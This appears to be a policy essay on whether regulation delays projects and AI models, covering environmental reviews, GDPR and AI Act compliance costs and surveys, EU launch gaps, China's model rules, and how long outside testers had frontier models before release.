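Agencies can protect themselves from lawsuits by studying more topics in more detail than the law requires, a practice known as "litigation-proofing". For example, a member of the public might complain that a draft statement overlooks a species of bat. A new study may take six months, but if the agency refuses to do it and a judge later agrees with the complaint, the agency may lose years. It therefore has good reason to do the study even if the bat is very unlikely to matter.

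Environmental impact statements have become longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423, most under 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, more than twice the usual 300-page maximum, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. In a survey cited by Bennon and Wilson, many Forest Service officials ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full statement.

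Bennon and Wilson think that litigation-proofing explains much of the contrast between energy and transport in their table. Private energy companies have their own money at risk during a review and want an answer quickly, so they accept a greater chance of a lawsuit. Highway agencies spend public money and can keep revising. Opponents also sued more often over projects when the agency had published a supplement to its statement. Bennon and Wilson doubt that supplements provoke lawsuits, and think it is more likely that agencies write them when they expect to be sued.

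Statements may have grown for reasons other than fear of judges. Agencies completed 1,776 full statements in 1976 and no more than 167 a year between 2010 and 2018, so the modern ones probably cover larger and more contentious projects on average. They must also cover laws that did not exist in 1971. Page counts can also fall quickly without any change in the courts. *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* (Rossetti, 2021), a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, reports that the median statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, which suggests that much of the length came from habit or from the preferences of the administration in office.

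How much AI developers would need to prepare their safety files for lawsuits depends on who can sue. If a testing law let outsiders challenge the quality of a developer's file in court, the developer would have a reason to write it for a judge as well as for the testers, and the time limit on the tests would not apply to that extra work.

### Whether quick reviews attract more lawsuits

If agencies write long statements to avoid lawsuits, shorter reviews might lead to more lawsuits. Rossetti reports that opponents were 1.4 times as likely to sue the Forest Service, which reviews quickly, as other agencies, but only 0.3 times as likely to sue the Federal Highway Administration, which reviews slowly. He warns that laws forcing agencies to work faster could backfire, because courts might send more statements back.

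Rossetti calls this a correlation. Bennon and Wilson explain that it compares agencies, matching each one's average review time with its rate of lawsuits. The Forest Service manages logging on public land, which has well-organised opponents. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, ten groups brought 67 percent of the appeals over forest management. The highway agency mostly pays for roads that states have asked for. Opponents would probably sue the Forest Service more often even if both agencies' reviews took equally long.

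Project-level data are mixed on whether shorter reviews are associated with more lawsuits. Among the energy projects in the table, solar and pipeline projects had the shortest reviews and the most lawsuits, while hydroelectric projects had the longest reviews and no lawsuits. Transport projects don't follow this pattern, since new highways had both longer reviews and more lawsuits than highway improvements. Bennon and Wilson included review time in a statistical analysis of individual projects, but the only factors they report as significantly linked to lawsuits are solar energy and supplementary statements.

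Recent rulings show that an agency can lose a case by deciding too soon. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reports that environmental groups won two logging cases because the Forest Service concluded that its plans would not seriously harm grizzly bears before it knew where dozens of miles of new roads would go. But the fault in both cases was missing information, and a short review can still cover everything important.

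Even if quicker reviews did cause lawsuits, they would probably still save time. If review length explained the whole difference in lawsuit rates between solar projects and new highways, quicker reviews would raise the chance of a lawsuit by 38 percentage points. At 19 months per suit, that would add about seven months on average, while the quicker reviews would save about seven years. The trade-off would be less favourable if the extra lawsuits led sponsors to abandon projects altogether.

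### Testing the explanations against recent changes

Three changes since 2023 bear on these arguments. The first is the two-year limit that Congress set that year, which tests whether a deadline alone can speed up reviews. The early results for 2024 are uncertain. CEQ reports that 41 percent of statements met the limit. The National Association of Environmental Professionals' *2024 Annual NEPA Report* (2025) puts the share at slightly over half, but also gives a median of 2.8 years. The association's two figures cannot both be right for the same set of statements, because if more than half had finished within two years, the median would be two years or less. CEQ's figures are at least consistent with each other.

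The two-year limit is hard to enforce. In February 2024 Signal Peak Energy asked a court to hold the government to it in reviewing a coal mine expansion in Montana. Six months later the judge ruled that the request was premature, because the agency might still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency published its statement in June 2025, and the court dismissed the case. If other judges follow this reasoning, a project's sponsor will be able to sue only after the agency has missed its deadline, too late to prevent the delay.

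In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, according to SCOTUSblog. It also held that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate oil projects at either end of the line. In a passage that Mondaq reprints, the Court said intrusive judges had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer statements. The ruling allows a test of the litigation-proofing theory, because reviews that began after it should be quicker and shorter if the Court was right.

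So far the ruling's effects have been visible mainly in the results of lawsuits. Agencies won more than 80 percent of 44 later decisions, according to *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Judges who found a fault increasingly left the approval in force while the agency corrected the fault, which should shorten the delay from a lost case. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, puts the agencies' success rate in appeals after the ruling at 92 percent, compared with 71 percent for 2025 as a whole. These numbers are small, as the 92 percent amounts to 11 outright wins and one partial win. Agencies were also already winning 80 percent of appeals in the decade before.

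Opponents are still suing, according to Bloomberg Government, and WilmerHale expects them to rely more on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act. A bill that passed the House in December 2025 would go further and give judges 180 days to rule, but it had not advanced in the Senate by March 2026. If judges met that deadline, a typical suit would take six months instead of 19. Since opponents sue over 28 percent of large projects, the average time saved across all large projects would be under four months.

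It will be hard to tell how much the ruling itself shortened reviews, because CEQ withdrew its common rules and many agencies rewrote their procedures within a few months of it. The Interior Department now lets applicants write their own reviews, which may save time or just move the work to before the review officially starts.

The Interior Department's emergency procedures of April 2025 are the most extreme test of how fast reviews can go. Under them, the department aims to finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and a full impact statement in about 28. That May it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The owner, Anfield Energy, broke ground in November, more than five months later.

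How much time Velvet-Wood gained depends on what the company would have done during an ordinary assessment, which takes about a year. If it would have made the same preparations during that year, it could have broken ground as soon as approval came, around May 2026, and the fast review saved about six months. If it would have waited for approval before spending any money, the fast review saved nearly a year. Velvet-Wood is also an easy case, because it reopens an old mine and disturbs little new land. The studies of lawsuits and construction described above follow projects approved before these procedures existed, so they cannot show whether other fast reviews brought construction forward. Opponents could still challenge these approvals in court, generally for up to six years, though most who sue over a federal decision do so within six months.

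## Surveys and cost accounts of compliance

Much of the work that a rule creates happens inside firms and doesn't appear in agencies' files. Researchers and trade bodies have surveyed firms about this work, and economists have added up the hours and wages it takes. These methods can show how many firms a rule affects and roughly what they spend. They rarely show how much time anyone lost, and the best-known figures depend heavily on who collected them and what they counted.

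### What AI startups did about the GDPR

Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, surveyed companies that sell AI products, some with European customers and some without. More than 65 percent had fewer than 50 employees, according to Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups*. About 70 percent said they had created a new role to deal with the GDPR, 63 percent had moved resources to complying with it, and about three-quarters had deleted data.

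A new post is a substantial cost for companies this small, since one full-time hire is 5 percent of the staff of a company of 20. But some startups may have given an existing employee the title of data protection officer and a few hours a week for the work, and the 70 percent would include them. The effect of the deletions is just as hard to estimate. Bessen and colleagues found that training data and frequent updates matter most to startups that use neural networks or combine many models. Deleting data could therefore set these companies back, whereas a startup that deleted old customer records nobody used would lose almost nothing.

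The most useful result is that startups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely than others in the sample to create a position or move resources, as one would expect if the law was the cause. However, startups that already sell abroad are probably larger and better organised, and might have hired compliance staff sooner anyway.

The survey covers only startups that existed and replied. It misses founders who dropped an idea because of the law, so it can't measure deterrence, which the studies of venture funding were meant to capture. Companies that had trouble with the law may also have been more likely to answer. The answers date from before the boom in generative AI and come mostly from very small firms, so they are a poor guide to a frontier developer with thousands of staff.

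### Why one German survey finds 52 percent and another 18

Bitkom, the German industry association, interviews about 600 companies by telephone for each of its data protection surveys. It asks whether they had innovation projects that failed or were abandoned in the past 12 months. Bitkom's *10 Jahre DS-GVO* (2026) breaks the answers down by type of project. The share of companies reporting such failures for data pools (large shared collections of data) rose from 41 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in the latest survey. The text dates the 59 percent to 2025, but the chart stops at 2023. The share for AI projects stayed between 31 and 36 percent.

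Martin and von Grafenstein report that, counting all types of project, between 56 and 100 percent of firms have said yes in every survey since 2020, compared with 14 percent in 2019. They suggest that the law took time to have an effect. A change in the question or method seems more likely, because the share at least quadrupled in about a year and Bitkom's own ten-year series leaves out the 2019 figure.

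Bitkom's most widely publicised figure is higher still. In *Datenschutz wird immer öfter zur Innovations-Bremse* (2025), 70 percent of firms had stopped plans for an innovation at least once because of data protection rules or uncertainty about them, up from 61 percent a year earlier. The question has no time limit, so a firm that dropped one project in 2019 still counts in 2025, and the share would tend to rise even if the law's effect never changed.

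ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, found much lower numbers. In its March 2024 survey, 26 percent of firms in the "information economy" said the GDPR had slowed innovation, and 18 percent said it had made new technologies such as AI difficult or impossible to use (ZEW, *Optimismus in der Informationswirtschaft*, 2024). Martin and von Grafenstein give the second figure as 24 percent, probably by mistake, since that is the share that said in 2020 that the law had slowed innovation.

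The most comparable result to ZEW's 18 percent comes from a Bitkom survey the same year, in which 52 percent of firms said data protection hindered their use of AI.

| | Bitkom, 2024 | ZEW, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Industry association | Research institute |
| Firms | About 600, from all sectors | About 1,000, from computing, media and professional services |
| Smallest firm | 20 employees | 5 employees |
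| Method | Telephone | Written questionnaire |
| Statement about AI | Data protection hinders the use of AI in our company | The GDPR has made the use of new technologies such as AI difficult or impossible |
| Firms agreeing | 52% | 18% |

The wording probably explains a large part of the gap. A rule that adds a week of paperwork hinders a project, so a firm could agree with Bitkom's statement but might not call the project difficult or impossible. "Data protection" is also broader than the GDPR, since it includes German federal and state law and the habits of a company's own lawyers.

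Firm size explains some of the remaining gap between the two surveys. ZEW mostly weights its answers by the number of firms, so small law practices and architects' offices dominate the result. In the ZEW survey, 30 percent of firms with at least 100 employees said the law had obstructed new technologies. Even if every firm in Bitkom's sample were that large, size would account for only 12 points of the 34-point gap.

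Bitkom also has an interest in the answer, because it campaigns for a looser law. It published the 70 percent figure for the GDPR's seventh anniversary, along with a statement by its president calling data protection Germany's number one brake on digitalisation. This interest need not make the answers false, but it can affect which questions Bitkom asks. Bitkom's *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 603 firms, none of which said that it had no problems with data protection or wanted to leave the GDPR as it is. In ZEW's survey, 2 percent of manufacturers and 7 percent of information-economy firms thought that the law's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. At those rates, Bitkom's sample should have included 12 to 42 such firms. It is a little surprising that none was content with the law, though even a satisfied firm may pick an improvement when an interviewer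 reads out a list.

Firms may also agree to a statement without thinking much about it. In the same 2025 survey, 59 percent called European data protection an advantage for developing AI in Europe, while 63 percent said that it drives AI developers out of the EU, so at least 22 percent must have said both. Both views could be true, since a strict law could help the companies that stay, but it is somewhat odd to hold them together.

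For these reasons, changes in the answers to the same question over time are more reliable than the level in any one year. In ZEW's surveys, the share of firms reporting obstructed technologies rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2024, and the share reporting slowed innovation rose from 24 to 26 percent. Many more firms were trying to use AI in 2024, so more of them had a project that the law could obstruct. The effect on each project may therefore have stayed the same or even shrunk, despite these modest rises.

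### What the answers reveal about delay

Neither survey measures how long projects were delayed or how many each firm dropped. A firm that abandoned one minor project out of fifty counts the same as a firm that abandoned its main product. Taken at face value, the surveys show that many German firms have lost at least one project to data protection rules, which the studies of funding and patents could show only indirectly. The econometric studies mostly found small effects, and both results could be right if most of the lost projects were small.

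The surveys are better at identifying the kind of burden firms face. In 2025, 82 percent of the firms Bitkom surveyed named uncertainty about the exact rules as a challenge, up from 35 percent in 2017. Nearly 80 percent complained that introducing a new tool always sets off a new round of checks. These checks are the closest thing to a gate in either survey, and the firms run them themselves.

Advice from the authorities sometimes shortened projects. Among firms that had used it, 27 percent said in 2021 that it helped them carry out innovative data projects faster, as did 40 percent in 2022 and 34 percent in 2023, according to Bitkom. These shares are higher than one might expect, since most of these firms said they were dissatisfied with the help. They are consistent with evidence from medical devices, where approval times fell after the FDA published guidelines.

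In ZEW's *Six Years of GDPR* (2024), 41 percent of respondents said they had reviewed and improved their processes because of the law, and a quarter said it had increased legal certainty. Only 6 percent thought it had been good for their business overall.

Some projects have reported far heavier burdens than those in the surveys. Martin and von Grafenstein quote a Scandinavian medical research group that said it had spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research over a three-year project. Even if that is literally true, the case is probably not typical. The group shared patients' records across borders, which is subject to some of the law's strictest provisions, and groups that had an easy time rarely write articles about it.

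### Where the AI Act's €400,000 and 17 percent come from

Cost accountants try to avoid relying on opinion by listing the tasks that a law requires, estimating the hours each task takes, and multiplying by a wage. The best-known estimates of this kind for AI are that the EU's AI Act costs about €400,000 per system and adds 17 percent to development costs. Both go back to a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law.

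The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated that meeting the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost about €29,300, or 17 percent of the development cost. Tests of accuracy and robustness made up more than a third of the compliance cost, and human oversight about a quarter. In a reply to critics, members of the CEPS team said the percentage applied only to companies that did none of this work already. A careful developer tests its software and keeps records whatever the law requires, so its additional cost would be lower. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk.

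A 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, made the €400,000 figure well known. The think tank said a small company deploying a high-risk system could face costs of up to that amount, which would cut its profits by 40 percent. The number matches the study's estimate for a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. Setting one up from nothing would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The upper setup figure plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400.

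But a company needs only one quality management system, however many AI products it sells, so with ten high-risk products the cost would be about €40,000 for each. Makers of medical devices and other regulated goods usually have such a system already. "€400,000 per system" is therefore right only for a company that has a single high-risk product, has no quality management system yet and pays the highest price in the range.

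Neither figure covers general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, and legislators added those later. Applying the 17 percent to such models would also give absurd results. For a $25 billion training run, it would come to $4.25 billion, 170 times what Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, allows for a large company's safety tests. The percentage in the CEPS study is high because the assumed system is cheap. Many compliance tasks cost about the same for a large product as for a small one, so the same €29,300 would be 3 percent of the cost of a €1 million system.

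### The dispute over testing at frontier developers

In a November 2025 estimate for frontier models on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander multiplies $25 million in testing costs by ten to allow for staff time and delay. The resulting $250 million is 1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run and about a third of a percent of a $75 billion one. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for a later round of rules, which he expects to include outside safety audits and checks on the location of chips.

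An error in the financial part of this estimate would probably matter little for the largest companies, since even if testing cost five times as much, it would be half a percent of the cost of the cheaper run. It would matter much more for a smaller developer, because $25 million is 2.5 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, before counting staff time and delay.

The multiplier is the weak part because it comes from informal conversations with an unstated number of people at AI companies, none of whom seems to have had records of how long the work took.

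Rohit Krishnan disputed the estimate in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argued that a budget share is meaningful only if safety work can be separated from everything else a company does, and that it never can be. In his view, compliance forces teams to coordinate, which slows every round of improvement. He put Facebook's legal department at about 2,000 of 80,000 staff, or 2.5 percent, but thought the strain on the business was far greater than that share. He also thought that compliance work would deter the young researchers AI companies want to hire.

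Alexander replied in Strange Loop Canon's comments that his multiplier already covered "coordination friction", so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan answered that he was happy to accept 1 to 2 percent as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but objected that friction limits how fast an organisation can move and so doesn't grow in proportion to spending.

Alexander is right that he had not ignored friction, but Krishnan's last point still holds. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and ten safety testers, about 1 percent of the staff. If every change to a model has to wait five days for the testers, and each change builds on the last, then 20 changes take 100 days longer. If researchers can start the next change while the testers check the previous one, the same ten people may add almost no delay. Testing takes up 1 percent of the budget in both cases, so estimating the delay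 requires knowing which steps have to wait for others.

Krishnan offers no measurement of his own, though. His Facebook example rests on his impression of the strain that lawyers cause, and he later explained that he had pieced together the figure of 2,000, which probably includes non-lawyers. He also accepts that the lawyers prevent enough trouble for the company to think them worth employing.

Another reader objected to the point about recruitment, saying that complying with the EU AI Act at a frontier developer mostly means designing and running evaluations, which is close to ordinary research and generally work people are happy to do. The same reader said that the leading companies already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, including tests with governments before release. If so, a law requiring these measures would add little to their costs, for the same reason that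 the AI Act's 17 percent overstates the burden on a careful developer. It would add more for a company that has been skipping the tests, or if it required extra documents.

### When a small cost changes what firms invent

Even a modest overhead can reduce innovation if it makes success less profitable. The best-known estimate of this effect comes from a study of French labour law, which imposes extra duties on companies once they have 50 employees, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used company and patent records to examine how firms near the threshold behaved.

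Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms with patents falls sharply just below 50 employees. Growth in demand in a firm's export markets is mostly beyond its control, and firms usually respond to it by inventing more. In the study, firms just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because a successful invention would make them hire past 50 employees and take on the extra duties.

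The second test is more convincing because it compares how firms of different sizes react to similar good news, whereas a dip below 50 employees could arise if some firms misreport their headcount or differ in other ways. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the economists fitted a model in which the duties act as a tax on the profits of every firm above the threshold. They found that the duties were equivalent to a profit tax of about 2.5 percent and lowered total innovation by between 5 and 6 percent. Most of the loss comes from firms inventing less because each invention earns them a little less.

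An earlier version of the paper found that the loss was in minor improvements, not radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a large jump. In surveys, German firms under the GDPR showed the opposite pattern, with fewer products new to the market and more that were new only to the firm. The kind of invention a rule discourages seems to depend on what the rule covers.

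In the French model, each 1 percent of profit tax reduces innovation by a little over 2 percent. If Alexander's 1 percent overhead acted like such a tax, a frontier developer would innovate about 2 percent less. That estimate is probably too high for the largest companies, because the French duties become more expensive as a firm hires and so reduce the reward for growing, while a $25 million testing bill hardly changes when a company trains a bigger model. Frontier developers also spend heavily because they hope for future profits and fear falling behind, so a slightly lower return is unlikely to make them cancel a training run.

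The French result applies better to developers just below the threshold where testing rules begin. Amodei's proposal, for example, covers only models above a set level of computing power. A company whose next model would cross such a threshold has much the same reason to hold back as a French firm with 49 employees, especially if testing would cost a lot relative to its training budget. Researchers could look for this effect in the same way, by checking whether unusually many training runs stop just short of the threshold.

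## Launch dates compared between countries

Surveys rarely show how many months a rule delays a product, but launch dates sometimes do. If a company releases a product in the United States in October and in the EU the following March, the gap is five months. Wardell made a similar comparison of the new drugs on sale in Britain and America. The gap between US and EU launches equals the delay caused by European law only if the company would otherwise have launched in both places on the same day, which is doubtful for some of the best-known AI products.

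### Six products that came late to Europe

Meta AI is the chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Sora is OpenAI's video generator, and Llama 4 is a family of Meta models that developers can download. Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple devices, and Siri AI is the new assistant that runs on it.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | GDPR |
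| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence (iPhone) | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | European law in general |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None at release | Open | European law in general |
| Siri AI (iPhone) | September 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 | 2 months so far | Digital Markets Act |

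The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple already blamed the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence in 2024, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*. For Sora and Llama 4, the explanation in press reports, from Fortune (2025) and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, is European regulation as a whole.

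As with environmental reviews, the length of a gap depends on where the count starts. Xataka On's *The EU's Regulatory Obsession Is Creating a World Where AI Will Advance* says Bard took two months to reach the EU. That is right counting from May 2023, when Google opened the chatbot to most of the world, but some American and British users had used it since March. The end date can be just as unclear. TechRepublic reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, came to Europe nine months late and had reached only eight member states when Llama 4 came out.

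Press lists also over-represent late products, because simultaneous launches are rarely reported. The delays are not limited to AI. Euronews (2025) includes Meta's social network Threads, which launched in the United States on 5 July 2023 and in the EU on 14 December, a delay probably caused by privacy concerns.

### Apple's dispute with Brussels

Siri AI offers the clearest evidence that a law caused a gap, because Apple released it to Europeans on some devices and not on others. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users can have it on Mac computers and the Vision headset, but not on the iPhone, the iPad or the Apple Watch, which relies on a paired iPhone. The GDPR, the size of the market and its languages are the same for a Mac as for an iPhone, but the DMA's duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad and not the Mac's.

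Apple says regulators' reading of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' messages, files and apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It designed an intermediary program to let rivals use the same features safely, and proposed launching Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the program over 18 months. The European Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the law does not stop Apple from introducing new products and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

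The two accounts are compatible. The law allows Siri AI in Europe if rivals get equal access from the first day, so the delay depends on how long Apple needs to provide that access. If it needs 18 months from the September 2026 release, Siri AI will reach European iPhones in March 2028. Apple has an interest in giving a long estimate, and it could have done much of this work while designing the assistant. But Apple says regulators rejected every proposal it made over several months, and building an interface is hard before knowing which design they will accept.

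Language explains part of the gap so far. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) reported that Siri AI would start in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish following in October. Apple announced more languages on 26 October. By 13 November, 60 days after the first release, it had announced no launch on European iPhones. Someone in Paris who wanted to use the assistant in French would have had to wait until 26 October anyway, so the dispute accounted for only 18 of those 60 days. German and Italian weren't on the October list, so the dispute had probably not yet delayed access for Germans and Italians who speak none of the supported languages. Similarly, Apple Intelligence came to European iPhones in the same update that first added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

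Companies may also delay launches to put pressure on regulators. The think tank CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect this, while the companies say they are being prudent. Apple announced the European delay on the day it unveiled Siri AI, and three weeks later its chief executive held talks with the EU's technology chief that an EU spokesperson called "constructive", according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Apple could have acted this way because it was bargaining or because it could not find a lawful design, and the launch dates cannot show which.

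### A count of 375 model releases

The best systematic count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent.

About nine in ten models reached the EU on time. If every late model had been delayed five months, as Apple Intelligence was, the average delay across all models would have been about 17 days. This figure only illustrates the scale, because models that never launch in the EU can't be included in an average delay.

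The researchers found 68 cases of late or missing releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was affected in both the EU and the UK. They tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as shortages of computing power or missing languages. The evidence came from public sources, probably the companies' own explanations in many cases, so the companies may have been bargaining here too.

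Data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier, and it held back image, audio and video models more than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that other laws, including the EU's AI Act, delayed any model. This seems to conflict with a report by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) that companies were citing the DMA for Apple's delays, the AI Act for OpenAI's and the GDPR for Meta's. However, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so in 2024 OpenAI could at most have been preparing for them. The DMA hardly features because GovAI counted models from four companies, not including Apple, whose products are the DMA cases in the table. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) suggests that any harm from the DMA and the AI Act may be yet to come.

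The UK kept nearly the same data protection law after it left the EU, yet fewer models launched late there. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Translation, which American companies don't need for Britain, could not account for the full difference of about 15 models, because only nine cases had non-regulatory causes.

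Delays became rarer, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggest this happened because companies built up their compliance staff and wanted to sell more widely, and because regulators clarified what the law required. By 2026 American national security policy may have been the bigger obstacle to European access, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for a time.

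Models that launched late in Britain or the EU were seldom the best available. Britain never had to wait for the model that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build the model into their own software from the first day.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority moved to block ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. The service returned on 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the suspension to measure how losing the chatbot affected programmers. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in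 Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly, though they resolved slightly fewer of the bugs and tasks listed on GitHub. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub since 2017, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the chatbot's faulty answers had been slowing beginners down, though ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

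Many Italians found ways round the ban. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymous network Tor. GitHub's own AI coding assistant still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Bard was also accessible, but Google had not yet opened it to the EU. Because people had these substitutes, the study is weak evidence of the effect of losing AI tools completely, and four days are too few to show the effect of a long delay.

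*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which covered about 8,000 users, reported in its first version that output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version, so the 50 percent figure is no longer good evidence that the ban hurt Italian developers.

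To bring ChatGPT back to Italy, OpenAI published more about the personal data it trains on, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. These changes did not require a new model, which helps explain why the return took only four weeks. Meta took 18 months to bring its chatbot to Europe, but it had no existing users of the chatbot there to win back.

### China's rules and the American frontier

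Most of the models that launched late in Europe belong to American companies, which could keep developing them at home. China is a better test of whether rules slow development, because its binding rules apply where its companies do their research. Sheehan (2026) argues in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones while working under the world's most burdensome AI regulation.

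China's most important rule, from 2023, requires companies to register a generative AI model with the government and test it before releasing it to the public. In the tests, the model must answer thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination, and get at least 90 percent of them "correct". Companies must also screen their training data. Sheehan considers these requirements far heavier than the 30-day voluntary testing programme that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

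At first the rule slowed releases. Some companies waited "several months" for approval. Sheehan gives no other duration and doesn't say how many companies waited that long. The rule also deterred others, which gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Enforcement later became quicker and more reasonable as officials learned from frequent meetings with the companies.

When the rule took effect, China's best models were far behind America's. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model performed so well that American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sheehan attributes the catch-up to research talent and engineering resources, and America's recent gains to its greater capital and computing power. He says policy matters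 far less than capital, talent and computing power.

Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, and China's progress doesn't prove that the rule did no harm. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without it, and companies that are behind can copy methods that the leaders had to invent. But if waiting for approval had delayed Chinese developers' research by several months on every model, it is hard to see how they could have closed so much of the gap.

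China may be a poor precedent because its rules mostly concern what a model may say, while American proposals concern dangerous abilities. A developer can often change a model's political answers late in training or filter them afterwards, but tests for help with biological weapons may need specialists and laboratory work. Chinese companies also know they must reach a 90 percent pass mark, and no comparable standard yet exists for the dangers that frontier testing would cover. Sheehan stresses that the Chinese rules are narrow and flexible, following an official slogan that translates as "small, fast, flexible", and that companies help write the technical standards. A fixed, poorly specified American test could therefore delay companies more than the Chinese one did.

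Registration is required before public release, so a Chinese company can train its next model while it waits. Screening the training data comes earlier and could slow research itself, but Sheehan does not separate the two effects.

The launch gaps and the Chinese record suggest that rules on release can keep a product from the public for months without noticeably slowing the research behind it. Consistent with this, Tomić and Dragičević found that Europe did better than the United States in AI patenting around the time of the AI Act, and that more AI inventors moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. This is weak evidence that the rules didn't slow research, because the EU was also spending heavily on chips and AI research, and most of the act's requirements did not yet apply.

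A late release can still slow companies that build on the product. Apple says developers in the EU cannot test Siri AI features for their iPhone apps, so a company in Lisbon that wants to use those features has to start later than one in Boston.

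## How long safety testing and government holds have delayed AI models

Developers of American frontier models often report how long outside testers had a model before launch. Since 2024, this has typically been between three working days and four weeks. These figures are closer to measures of review time than of delay. In 2026, the US government also held back models from two companies, one for 19 days and the other for 13. These holds are closer to true delays, because Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had said when it planned to release its own.

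### How long outside testers have had

With each release, developers of frontier models usually publish a "system card" that describes what the model can do and how they tested it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates in these cards and in the testers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but each entry quotes the original document. The testers in this table include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

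| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Not stated; recruiting began 7 months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 10 weeks before launch and 6 after |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
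| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, with 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
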